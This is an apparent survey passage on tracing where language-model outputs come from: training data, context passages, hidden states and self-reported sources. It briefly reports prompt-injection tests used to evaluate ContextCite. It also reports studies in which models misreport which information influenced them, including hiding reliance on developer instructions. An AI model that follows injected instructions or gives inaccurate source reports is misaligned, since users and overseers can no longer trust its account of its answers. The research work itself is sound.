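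Liu, Blanton and colleagues consider influence functions unworkable for trillions of tokens because they require too much computation. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty applied the method to Olmo 3. They sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in its training data, less than half a percent. The resulting paper, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), describes the scores for single documents as too noisy for its purpose, so the researchers combined them into 576 categories. They found that literature mattered most for questions about social situations. When they made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents, its score on those questions fell further than when they made it unlearn random ones. This is evidence that a category of text contributes to a general ability, but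 it doesn't show which documents led to a particular sentence in a chat.

Confirming such estimates by retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of GPU time for this. Searching for documents that the model represents internally in a similar way to its answer, as in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), takes less computation. This search could find paraphrases, but its developers also say that they measure similarity, not influence.

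### GitHub Copilot's code references

GitHub Copilot, a commercial AI coding assistant, can already show programmers when its suggestions match public code. The feature began in June 2022 as a filter that blocked matching suggestions of at least 150 characters, ignoring spaces (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022). Some programmers wanted to see where the code appeared and under what licence. GitHub began testing references to matching code in August 2023 (GitHub, 2023) and later made them generally available.

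According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot compares each suggestion and the surrounding code, in stretches of about 150 characters, against an index of all public repositories on GitHub. If the user or their employer has chosen to block matches, Copilot discards matching suggestions. Otherwise, when the user accepts a matching suggestion, Copilot logs the addresses of the files that contain the code and the name of any licence it found. In the chat window, Copilot shows a link to these details with the response. It does not check suggestions that the user has altered.

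GitHub says that matches typically occur in less than one percent of suggestions. They are rare largely because GitHub requires a long match. OLMoTrace sets no minimum length and keeps a fixed share of spans from every answer, so it will highlight something in almost any text. A high minimum length would make highlights rare in prose as well. Aerni and colleagues found 100-character matches in only about 2.5 percent of the texts their models generated.

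Copilot's index also differs from the model's training data. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so a match may point to code written after the model was trained, and the index may miss a source whose owner deleted it before a refresh. This difference matters less to a programmer who wants to respect a licence than to someone who wants to know where the code came from. It also lets GitHub offer the feature without disclosing any training data.

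Renaming a few variables can hide a copied piece of code from an exact search. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) address this by retrieving the 100 most similar files with a small neural network, then ranking them by the short fragments they share with the generated code. They tested the system on 100,000 files, replacing some of the repeated names in each query with random strings. For excerpts of 60 tokens or more, it beat a standard plagiarism detector by up to 5.4 percent, and its search time grows much more slowly than the detector's as the collection gets larger. They present the results as candidate sources and do not claim that the model memorised any of them.

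## ContextCite: measuring which passage in the prompt caused a sentence

To test whether a page in the context made a model write a sentence, researchers can run the model again without the page. This is called an ablation, and it is far easier than testing a training document, which would require training the model again without that document. Ablation works on anything in the context, so it can trace a sentence to the user's message as well as to a retrieved page.

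*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named this task context attribution. The method divides the context into sources, which can be documents, paragraphs, sentences or single words, and scores each source for how strongly it caused a statement in the answer. The paper's experiments mostly use sentences as sources and always leave the user's question in place. In the museum example, a developer tracing "You will be in Harnwick on Tuesday" would also have to treat the user's sentence about the date as a source.

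### Removing one source at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out. The model does not write a new answer. Instead, the software gives it the finished answer with a context that lacks one source, and reads off the probability of every token. If R is the answer, Q the question and C the context, the score of source sᵢ is

LOOᵢ = log P(R | Q, C) − log P(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that removing the source halves the probability of the answer. To score a single sentence, the software counts only that sentence's tokens and leaves the earlier part of the answer in place.

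Leave-one-out requires one run of the model, or pass, for each source, plus one with the full context. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' test sets, the context is a Wikipedia article with 166 sentences on average. With each sentence as a source, an article of average length needs 167 passes.

The method also fails when two sources contain the same fact. Suppose the search returns two pages, A and B, that both give the museum's closing day, and that the sentence "The museum does not open on Tuesdays" has these probabilities:

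| Pages in the context | Probability of the sentence |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| B only | 0.88 |
| A only | 0.87 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing A lowers the probability by 0.02, and removing B lowers it by 0.03. The logarithmic formula gives the same figures after rounding. By these scores, neither page matters, but the model would probably have written something else if both had been removed.

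### Removing random subsets

ContextCite removes several sources at once. Each ablation is a list v of ones and zeros, with 1 for a source that stays and 0 for one that goes, and every source has an even chance of staying. The software records f(v), the probability of the original statement with that reduced context, and converts it to log-odds:

g(v) = log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) )

After a few dozen ablations, it fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the list of sources present:

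g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weight wᵢ is the score of source i. With n ablations, the software chooses b and the weights to minimise

(1/2n) × Σⱼ (g(vⱼ) − b − w · vⱼ)² + λ × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

The first part is the squared error of the predictions. The second is a sparsity penalty, known as LASSO, which sets small weights to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use λ = 0.01.

With two pages there are only four possible ablations, so the museum example can include them all. A plain least-squares fit to the probabilities, with neither log-odds nor penalty, gives each page the average probability with the page minus the average without it:

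A: (0.90 + 0.87)/2 − (0.88 + 0.10)/2 = 0.395

B: (0.90 + 0.88)/2 − (0.87 + 0.10)/2 = 0.405

Both pages now get about 0.40, which describes their role much better than 0.02 and 0.03. But the fit is poor. It predicts an impossible probability of 1.09 with both pages, and 0.29 with neither. Using log-odds solves the first problem because they can take any value. On that scale the weights are about 2.15 and 2.24, and the penalty reduces each by 0.04. The model then predicts 0.96 with both pages but still 0.23 with neither, because a sum of separate contributions cannot express that either page alone is enough.

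Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the linear model may break down when many sources contain the same information. A web search for opening hours, for example, could easily return ten pages that give the closing day. If any one of them were enough, removing a page would change the sentence's probability only when the random draw had also removed the other nine, which happens once in 512 ablations. The chance that at least one of 32 ablations removes all ten is about 3 percent. Otherwise the probability hardly changes and every page gets a score near zero. A developer could group the pages into a single source, since any part of the context can count as one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few ablations to check whether the fitted model predicts them.

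### How well the scores work

ContextCite needs few ablations because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences in the context. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the context's 98 sentences accounted for most of the effect, and 32 ablations were enough to find them. In theory, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences the statement relies on, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences in the context.

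Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three sets: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require facts from several documents, and summaries of news articles. Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini wrote the answers. The researchers measured how far the log-probability of a statement fell when they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores ranked the effects of removing random subsets. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and several methods that need less computation, and more ablations improved its results. Leave-one-out needs one ablation per sentence, so the difference in computation depends on the length of the context. ContextCite needs about a fifth as much as leave-one-out for the Wikipedia articles, but about the same amount for the news articles, which average only 32 sentences.

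A method scores well on both measures if it predicts ablations well, which ContextCite learns to do. Prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a page to change the model's answer, provides a more independent test because the researchers know the cause in advance. On Llama-3-8B, the hidden instruction had the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks. On Phi-3-mini, it came first in 90 percent of 20 handwritten attacks and 85 percent of 22 computer-generated ones. In one apparent miss, ContextCite traced a refusal to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The score was right, because the model refused over that sentence even without the attack. However, hidden instructions are unusually strong causes, and an ordinary fact that appears on several pages is harder to trace.

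A high score is evidence that a sentence came from a passage, whether or not the passage supports it, so ContextCite should also identify passages that the model has misread. To look for mistakes, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sources and asked whether its answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions from each of two sets, this separated right answers from wrong ones better than showing the model the whole context again. A link to the misread passage would help readers catch mistakes in the same way.

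A low score is harder to interpret. The same information may appear elsewhere in the prompt, or the model may have learned the fact in training. A sentence can also depend on the context indirectly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that first states that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. When the software removes the passage with his birth date, the answer's first sentence still contains it, so the passage may get a low score for the sentence about his age. Likewise, in the museum answer, "Wednesday would be a better day to visit" follows the sentence about Tuesdays, which stays in place when the software removes the page.

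Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbours. If a page introduces two museums in turn and continues with "It closes on Tuesdays", deleting the sentence about the second makes "it" refer to the first. Removing whole paragraphs causes this problem less often, and there are fewer of them to test.

### Cheaper ways to estimate the effect

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 ablations take 32 times as much computation as generating the answer. The ablations can run in parallel, the same set can be used for every sentence in the answer, and a chatbot could wait to run them until the user asks for the sources. Even so, this is a lot of computation for a feature that many users would never open.

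Attention scores need only one pass through the model. As a language model computes each token, it assigns a weight to every earlier token, which determines how much information it takes from that token. A source's score is the sum of the weights on its tokens. Gradient scores measure how much the answer's probability would change if the vectors representing the source's tokens changed slightly, which takes one forward and one backward pass. Neither method tests what happens when a source is removed, so the scores are indirect evidence of cause. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

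Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, kept leave-one-out but made it cheaper with three shortcuts:

- Caching reuses the model's calculations for all the text before the removed source. This halves the arithmetic in theory and made the method about 1.6 times faster in practice, with the same scores apart from rounding.
- Paragraph-first scoring removes whole paragraphs, keeps the most influential ones and tests only their sentences. For Llama 3.1 70B, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
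- A smaller model from the same family can read the large model's answer and calculate the probabilities in its place. Its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model when the small model had 8 billion parameters, and 0.88 when it had 1 billion.

At best, the combined shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and attribution then took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 questions from each of three sets, with contexts that ranged from Wikipedia articles to research papers. They found that AttriBoT could match ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less computation. But they defined accuracy as agreement with exact leave-one-out. That measure favours a method built to approximate leave-one-out, and it shares leave-one-out's failure to detect sources that duplicate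 each other. The paragraph-first shortcut could also make the result erratic. If it kept page B in the museum example and discarded A, removing the relevant sentence from B would lower the probability from 0.88 to about 0.10, and B would get all the credit.

SelfCite, a 2025 method by Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues, instead does the ablations during training and uses them as a reward to improve the citations a model writes. A model trained this way can cite with roughly the compute it normally uses to generate text. Its citations are again predictions, because although the training used measured effects, nobody has measured the effect for the answer at hand.

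### A guarantee for long prompts

None of these shortcuts comes with a proof of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, provide one for a new way of estimating leave-one-out scores, published in November 2026. Their method can turn a source down gradually. A weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 reduces the attention the model pays to source i, where 0 leaves the source intact and 1 removes it. If φ(w) is the log-probability of the answer, a Taylor series approximates the result of removing source i alone:

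φ(eᵢ) ≈ φ(0) + ∂φ/∂wᵢ + second-order term + third-order term + …

Here 0 stands for the full context and eᵢ for the context without source i. A single backward pass gives the first-order term for every source. To estimate the higher-order terms, the method changes all the sources together by random amounts, calculates the resulting change in the gradient and works out how much each source contributed to it. It repeats this with new random amounts, discards the most extreme results and averages the rest. It then removes the sources with the least certain estimates one by one to measure their effects exactly.

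The proof assumes stability, which means that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. Under that assumption, the number of model calls needed for an error of ε is proportional to

√log(1/ε) / ε

This formula does not include the number of sources, so a prompt of a million tokens needs no more calls than one of a hundred thousand. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

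With the settings in the proof, that constant brings the number of calls to about 19,500 for an error of one sixteenth (on a scale set by the stability assumption) and a 99 percent chance of success. Leave-one-out would need fewer calls for any context with fewer sources than that. Proofs of this kind tend to use larger constants than necessary, and the experiment used only eight random draws per trial. But it tested only one question about 12 short passages, on a model with 1 billion parameters. The software removed the passage that contained the answer to measure its effect exactly, then estimated the effects of the other eleven. Liaw and colleagues call their experiments "extremely minimal" and note that testing each passage separately might be faster at this size. The method also needs gradients, so only someone with access to the model's weights can run it.

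### Conversations with many steps

Many chatbots now work as agents, which call tools and act on the results over many steps. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer "your travel insurance will provide a full refund" in turn 28 of a conversation. An ordinary attention score points to turn 27, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. In turn 24, the agent had established that the customer was eligible, using a health reason the customer gave in turn 23 and a booking record from turn 9, which it had found with the user ID from turn 3.

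Tokengeist traces such a chain backwards. It scores all earlier turns, follows up to three of the highest-scoring ones and repeats the process for each, to a depth of eight. It stops at user messages and developer instructions. When it reaches a tool's output, it goes straight to the turn where the agent called the tool, without running the model.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,592 spans from 622 conversations. With averaged attention as the scoring method, the share of original sources found rose from 11–38 percent to 82–94 percent, depending on the model and the set of conversations. The low starting point makes the gain look somewhat more impressive than it is, because a single search for similar text already found 58.5 percent on ConFETTI, one of the two sets. The table shows the running time and accuracy of five scoring methods on ConFETTI. Accuracy is the F1 score for the links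 between turns, as a percentage, and times are for one span on one graphics processor.

| Scoring method | Passes per use | Seconds, used once | Seconds, traced back | F1, used once | F1, traced back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.16 | 26.7 | 37.4 |
| Averaged attention | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 38.4 | 70.3 |
| AT2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40.2 | 72.4 |
| AttnTrace | 30 | 3 | 12 | 24.5 | 42.5 |
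| ContextCite | 64 | 9.5 | 23.3 | 38.1 | 65.8 |

AT2 weights the model's attention signals by how well they predict the effects of ablations, and AttnTrace averages attention over passes that each use a random part of the context. Tracing back improved every method. For averaged attention, more than half of the gain on this set came from the fixed link between a tool's output and the call that produced it. Chatbot software already logs that link, so developers could record it with almost no extra work.

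ContextCite took about 40 times as long as attention and did slightly worse. It may have done worse partly because Tang and colleagues used only 64 ablations, while a typical conversation had 77 sentences. GPT models drew the reference graphs for the test, and the researchers reviewed a sample and settled a few disputed cases by hand. A method therefore scores well by finding where the information appeared earlier, whether or not the agent used it, so the test does not measure causes. Tokengeist also treats each turn as one unit and cannot split up a single answer, so the sentence about Wednesday would still be difficult to trace.

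### Models that outsiders cannot open

Running ablations on a commercial model requires the probability it assigns to a given text, and attention and gradient scores require its weights. A company has both for its own model, but everyone else needs a substitute. AttriBoT shows that a small model can work well as a substitute for a large one, but its small models came from the same families as the large ones and had the same training data. Tokengeist went further and used small open models to trace conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Tracing back helped as consistently on these conversations as on ones the open models had generated themselves, which suggests that the approach does not require the original model.

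But a substitute model can only show how the context affects its own output. If GPT-4.1 had drawn the museum's closing day from its training data, an open model that hadn't learned this fact would still trace the sentence to the retrieved page.

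## Telling the model's own knowledge from the document it was given

Suppose again that the search for the Harnwick museum returns the local history page about the convent. The model writes the convent sentence with a probability of 0.93 when that page is in its context and 0.85 when it has no page. The wording is the same either way, so readers cannot tell its source from the answer, and an interface that uses a colour to mark model knowledge would need other evidence.

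An ablation doesn't settle the matter. The page's leave-one-out score is log(0.93/0.85), or 0.09, and an irrelevant page about the museum's car park would also score close to zero. Two pages that both give the closing day cause the same difficulty, but there the software can remove both. Here the second copy of the fact is in the weights, and nobody can cleanly remove one fact from them. The lower row of this table is therefore normally missing, and its figures are only a supposition:

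| | Page in the context | No page |
|---|---|---|
| Model that learned about the convent in training | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Same model without that fact | 0.90 | 0.02 |

With all four figures, the average effect of the page is (0.08 + 0.88)/2 = 0.48, and the average effect of the training is (0.03 + 0.83)/2 = 0.43. Each is nearly sufficient alone, so they contribute almost equally. With only the upper row, the page seems to contribute 0.08, and the sentence looks as if it came entirely from the model's own knowledge.

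### Teaching a model the facts first

Researchers can fill in both rows by teaching a model facts it lacks. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) did this by further training Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on cybersecurity texts. When tested on multiple-choice questions without any documents, Llama's score rose from 42.2 to 76.6 percent, and Qwen3 8B's from 53.8 to 96.8 percent.

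They then gave the models 1,987 questions, each with six relevant passages, three from the texts used in the extra training and three from texts they had held back. They tested four context attribution methods: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM (which searches a long context by repeatedly splitting it in half) and TokenShapley (which compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the context).

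These methods produce scores, not source labels, so Trinh and colleagues added rules to convert one into the other. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, the rule takes each passage's share of the positive scores:

share of passage i = sᵢ / (s₁ + … + s_k)

With k passages, a share of at least 1/k is labeled "context", and a smaller share is labeled "model knowledge". The reasoning is that removing a passage should change little if the model has already learned its content. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the label also depends on how well the model can produce the answer with no context.

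The labels were right about half the time, as guesses would be. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama. Moving the cut-off did not help on the two 8-billion-parameter models for which Trinh and colleagues report this.

The choice of questions made a poor result likely. The test counted only questions that the model, without documents, answered incorrectly before the extra training and correctly after it. The trained model could therefore answer them without any of the six passages, including the three it had never seen, so removing either seen or unseen passages should have had little effect. The labels also record whether a passage was in the training texts, not where the answer came from. The test reproduces the convent problem faithfully, but it cannot show that a better method would find a single true source.

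The rules would also fail on the convent sentence for a simpler reason. If the history page is the only passage and its score is positive, its share is 1, so the rules label the sentence "context" whether the score is 0.09 or 2.

Trinh and colleagues also compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after the extra training. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most, agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56. The three methods that use the answer's probability tended to give lower scores after the training. A chatbot that displayed only high-scoring pages could therefore drop the page that confirms the convent, because the model had learned the fact, and leave the reader with nothing to check.

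### Comparing internal states with and without a document

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for the difference inside the model. They ran each model twice, with and without a passage, and recorded its hidden states, the vectors that each layer of the model computes. For layer ℓ, the score is

score = (h_with − h_without) · v

where h_with and h_without are the hidden states at the last token and v is the direction in which the differences vary most. A classifier combined the scores from several layers to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data.

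On nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen passage from the training data higher than a randomly chosen passage from outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. Standard measures based on the probability the model assigns to the passage's text reached only 0.55 to 0.60.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not identify the source of an answer, because the local history page could have been in the training data and the model could still have taken the word "convent" from the copy in its context. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their method as a basis for later work.

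The study's labels are also doubtful. It counted Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 as training data and passages from after February 2018 as unseen. But the models date from 2024, and their developers very probably trained them on later Wikipedia text too. The classifier may have partly learned to tell older subjects from newer ones. A control with passages on similar topics lowered the AUC by at most 0.06, but those passages still differed in date.

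On another collection, MIMIR, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues say this is because MIMIR's seen and unseen texts come from different kinds of source. That explanation is hard to accept, because such a difference would normally make the two groups easier to separate.

### Probes trained on single-source examples

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of what a model is doing from the model's hidden states. To train one to recognise sources, researchers need examples whose source they already know. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) introduces AttriWiki, a data set of such examples, in which the model has only one source available.

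They started with 20,000 Wikipedia pages and picked up to three names from each passage. Three kinds of prompt tested whether the model could supply a name without the full passage. If any of them worked, GPT-4o-mini deleted every mention of the name from the passage, so the model could supply it only from its training. If none worked, the name stayed in the passage, where the model had to find it. This produced about 24,000 to 27,000 examples each for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

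The main probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states h₁ to h_L from all the layers and converts it into a probability:

h̄ = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

P(model knowledge) = σ(w · h̄ + b)

Training sets the layer weights α, the vector w and the number b, and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. At the first token of the model's answer, the probe had an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92, averaged over the two labels. It did slightly better at the last token of the name, and a small neural network reached 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the passage scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the passage's wording helps predict the label but doesn't account for most of the probe's accuracy.

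These figures are weaker evidence for a source mark than they seem, because an ordinary text search could do the same job on AttriWiki. If the name is in the passage, the source is the context, and if not, it is the model's knowledge. A probe is useful only where a text search fails. Brink and colleagues tested three harder situations with questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

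| Situation | Verdict of a text search | Verdict of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer, and the passage is unrelated | Model knowledge | Model knowledge in 92% of cases |
| As above, but the unrelated passage happens to contain the answer's words | Context | Model knowledge in 72.4% of cases |
| The model knows the answer, and the passage also gives it | Context | Context in 87.1% of cases |

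The middle row is the best evidence that the probe detects more than matching words. The neural network scored only 54.1 percent there, although it had done slightly better than the simpler probe on AttriWiki. Brink and colleagues conclude that the network had learned shortcuts.

The last row covers cases like the convent sentence, where nobody knows the right label because either source could have supplied the answer. Brink and colleagues interpret the 87.1 percent as evidence that models prefer the context in such cases. That may be correct, but the probe's training data included no examples with two sufficient sources, so the probe may instead have detected only that the passage contained a relevant answer.

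The probes are also less accurate on facts that aren't encyclopedic. On questions where a document contradicted what the model had learned, their overall F1 was 0.77 to 0.81, higher than an earlier probe's on all three models. For facts about companies and their products, which AttriWiki hardly covers, F1 was 0.37 to 0.63. Brink and colleagues add that the method works poorly on text that has no clear name to examine, so it would not be usable on the museum answer's recommendation to come on Wednesday.

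### What a source report depends on

Asking the model to report its source is much simpler than training a probe, but the report could be a plausible story made up after the fact. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) found that the report depends on something more specific.

While a model processes text, the software stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at each layer. The model uses this store, the KV cache, when it processes later tokens, so it does not have to process the whole conversation again. The stored vectors for the words "capital of France" depend on what came before them, including any document. Two conversations can therefore contain the same question and answer but have different cached states.

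Afendulev and colleagues tested two OLMo and two Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They started from 155 simple facts and gave the models one-sentence documents. When the document stated that the capital of France was Tokyo, the model answered "Tokyo" and reported that it had used the document. When the document was about snow, it answered "Paris" and reported that it had used its own knowledge.

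In the first experiment, the researchers either deleted the document's part of the cache or replaced it with an unrelated fact after the models had answered, but before asking them about the answer's source. None of the models' reports about the source changed, even though the models could quote the replacement when asked.

Next, they left the document unchanged and replaced the cached state of the question and answer with that from another conversation. Both conversations contained the answer "Paris", but only one had a document that supported it. Every report then matched the conversation that the new state came from. With longer Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2 to 100 percent of reports did.

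The researchers could also change reports without a transplant. On the two smaller models, they calculated the average difference d between the cached values with a supporting document and with an irrelevant one, and then edited the values of a finished answer:

new value = old value ± 3d

This reversed 98.9 to 100 percent of the reports, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1 percent. A weaker edit of 2d, made while the model was answering, switched the answer itself between the document's version and the remembered one in 51 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the model and the direction.

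So a model's source report depends on traces of the earlier computation, not on a fresh comparison of the answer with the document. But Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the traces record that the model used a document or only that a relevant one was available. When the document said "Paris", the models reported it as their source, although they would have answered "Paris" without it. Likewise, a model would probably credit the local history page for the convent.

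The researchers kept only conversations in which the unedited model had given the expected answer and the expected report, because they wanted to see what would change the report. The near-perfect rates therefore don't measure accuracy either. The researchers also always preserved the original state of the question and answer or replaced it on purpose. A chatbot that drops old pages from a long conversation and processes the rest again would create a new state, which might change its report.

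Controlling which source a model follows is also different from explaining how it chooses. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that an internal signal may predict which source a model follows, and editing that signal may change the answer, even if the unedited model does not use it to choose. To address this, its experiment swaps naturally occurring values of such a signal between prompts that present the same false claim with high and low authority.

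### Measuring and improving source reports

Measuring accuracy requires a definition of a correct report. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on what the model answers when a piece of information is missing. The model answers once with the information and then four times without it. If the first answer is not the one the information points to, the information counts as non-influential. If it is, the information counts as influential when the model repeats that answer in at most one of the four later runs, and as non-influential when it does so in three or four. Cases with two repeats are not scored.

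A report makes an omission if it fails to credit influential information, and a false attribution if it credits non-influential information. Balanced accuracy combines the two:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false attribution rate)/2

A model that always credits the information, or never does, scores 0.5.

Applied to the museum, this definition gives a fairly clear verdict. If each answer without the page has a 0.85 chance of mentioning the convent, the chance that at least three of four do so is

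0.85⁴ + 4 × 0.85³ × 0.15 = 0.89

The page would therefore count as non-influential 89 percent of the time, unscored about 10 percent and influential about 1 percent. A correct report would not credit the page.

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven leading commercial models in October 2026 on 1,708 trivia questions and common misconceptions. The user suggested an answer, once correctly and once wrongly, and the model had to end its reply with a line stating which information it had relied on. Five of the models show the range:

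| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

Most models fail to credit a suggestion that changed their answer far more often than they credit one that didn't. However, suggestions rarely changed their answers. They changed Claude Opus 5.5's answer in 126 of about 3,400 replies, so its omissions affect only about one reply in thirty. But when this model credited the user's suggestion, it was right only about one time in six. It correctly credited the suggestion in 10 percent of the 126 replies (about 13) and falsely credited it in 2 percent of the rest (about 65).

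Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to report more accurately which information influenced their answers, using a method called CREDIT. The model answers questions with and without added information, and software works out which information was influential. The software then rewrites only the final line of each reply, leaving the reasoning and answer unchanged, and the researchers train the model on the corrected replies. The method needs no human labels. Balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90.

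The improvement came from the labels, since training on the same replies with the final lines shuffled left the score at 0.50. When the model was trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, those acknowledgements scored 0.74, but the final line, which the user sees, stayed at 0.50.

A simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores between 0.76 and 0.89 on this test, and for two of the trained models it beats CREDIT on the largest set of questions. It works because a model that repeats a wrong suggestion has usually been influenced by it. The rule is useless for the convent sentence, because the answer would match the page whether or not the page influenced it. When Zhou and colleagues counted only answers that agreed with the suggestion, CREDIT scored 0.69 to 0.82 on their three main models, compared with 0.49 to 0.68 before training.

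Agreement between the answer and the information provided remains the main cause of false attributions. In a closer analysis of one trained model, Qwen3-8B, 139 of 142 false attributions involved such agreement. When its answer agreed with the information, the model wrongly credited the information in 16 percent of cases if it gave the same answer in all four runs without it, and in 40 percent if it did so in three of the four. If the model has a 0.85 probability of giving the same answer in each run without the local history page, these rates imply that it would wrongly credit the page about a quarter of the time.

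The convent page is a retrieved document, and the results for documents are somewhat worse than for suggestions. On 200 science questions with passages that argue for a wrong answer, the untrained Qwen3-8B credited 98 percent of influential passages but also 65 percent of non-influential ones. After training, it credited 86 to 92 percent of influential passages and 21 to 38 percent of non-influential ones. When an answer depended on a note in the developer's instructions, which were hidden from the user, the trained model usually failed to disclose this and reported that it had relied on nothing.

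### Why the same sentence gets different labels

With the local history page in the context, the probe would probably label the convent sentence "context", and the models in the cache experiments would probably report the page as their source. Under Zhou and colleagues' definition, the correct report is that the answer did not depend on the page. All of these can be true at once, just as someone who knows a friend's phone number may still read it off a screen while dialling. The probe is meant to detect whether the model took the answer from the page, while the runs without the page show whether it would have given the same answer anyway.

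Differences in the data also largely explain why the probe reached 0.96 while Trinh and colleagues got near-chance results. Brink and colleagues made sure that one source was missing, whereas Trinh and colleagues scored questions for which the model needed none of the passages. Neither group ran both methods on the same examples, so the results don't show that hidden states reveal sources better than ablations do.

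A "model knowledge" colour is easier to assign when a claim has only one possible source. If an answer mentions a convent and no page, file or message contains anything about it, the claim must have come from the model's weights, whether as a memory or an invention, and comparing the texts is usually enough to establish that. If a page does mention the convent, the colour needs a narrower meaning that developers can test, such as "the model also gives this answer without the page". No experiment has yet shown that a probe can identify which source the model actually used when either would have been enough.

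### Access to the model

| Method | Access needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation scores | Probabilities of a given text | One or more passes per answer |
| Comparing internal states | Hidden states | A second run without the document |
| Probe | Hidden states | Almost none per answer, but a new probe for each model |
| Editing the cache | Reading and changing the KV cache | For research only |
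| Answering again without the page | Ordinary text output | One to four more answers per source |
| Source report | Ordinary text output | One more line or question |
| Training better source reports | Weights | Training, then one more line per answer |

Unlike the other attribution methods, TokenShapley needs hidden states. A probe takes little money or computing time for the company that runs the model. To add a further model, Brink and colleagues spent $2.33 on GPT-4o-mini and up to about ten hours on one graphics processor. The company may have to repeat this work if it retrains the model.

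Developers who use a commercial model through an API can usually only ask the model for a source report or generate the answer again. Generating it again is far more accurate by Zhou and colleagues' definition. One extra answer without the suggestion reproduced their labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. This figure is optimistic because that answer was one of the four used to determine each label. The number of extra answers needed also rises quickly with the number of pieces of information. For two pieces, their procedure takes eight extra answers, and it can still miss cases where either piece would have been enough.

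## HaLLMark and writing tools that separate the user's words from the AI's

When people write a document with an AI's help, the text editor can separate their words from the AI's without examining the model. The editor receives each change as a keystroke, a paste or an insertion from a built-in AI, so it can record the source of each character as it arrives.

The record can be very simple. *Markdown Annotations*, an open format from iA, the company behind the writing app iA Writer, keeps it in a block at the end of the text file. The published example covers a text of 95 characters and lists the starting position and length of each stretch:

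| Author | Start, length | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0,20; 33,4; 45,6; 62,4 | 34 characters |
| AI | 20,13; 37,8; 51,11; 66,29 | 61 characters |

iA Writer stores a block of labels that record who wrote each range of characters. In one example, the first 20 characters are the human's, the next 13 are the AI's, and so on, with the AI writing 64 percent of the text overall. iA Writer updates the labels as the user types. If someone opens the file in another program and adds six characters at the beginning, every label is six characters off. iA Writer can detect such a change and warn the user, presumably because the block also contains a code calculated from the original text.

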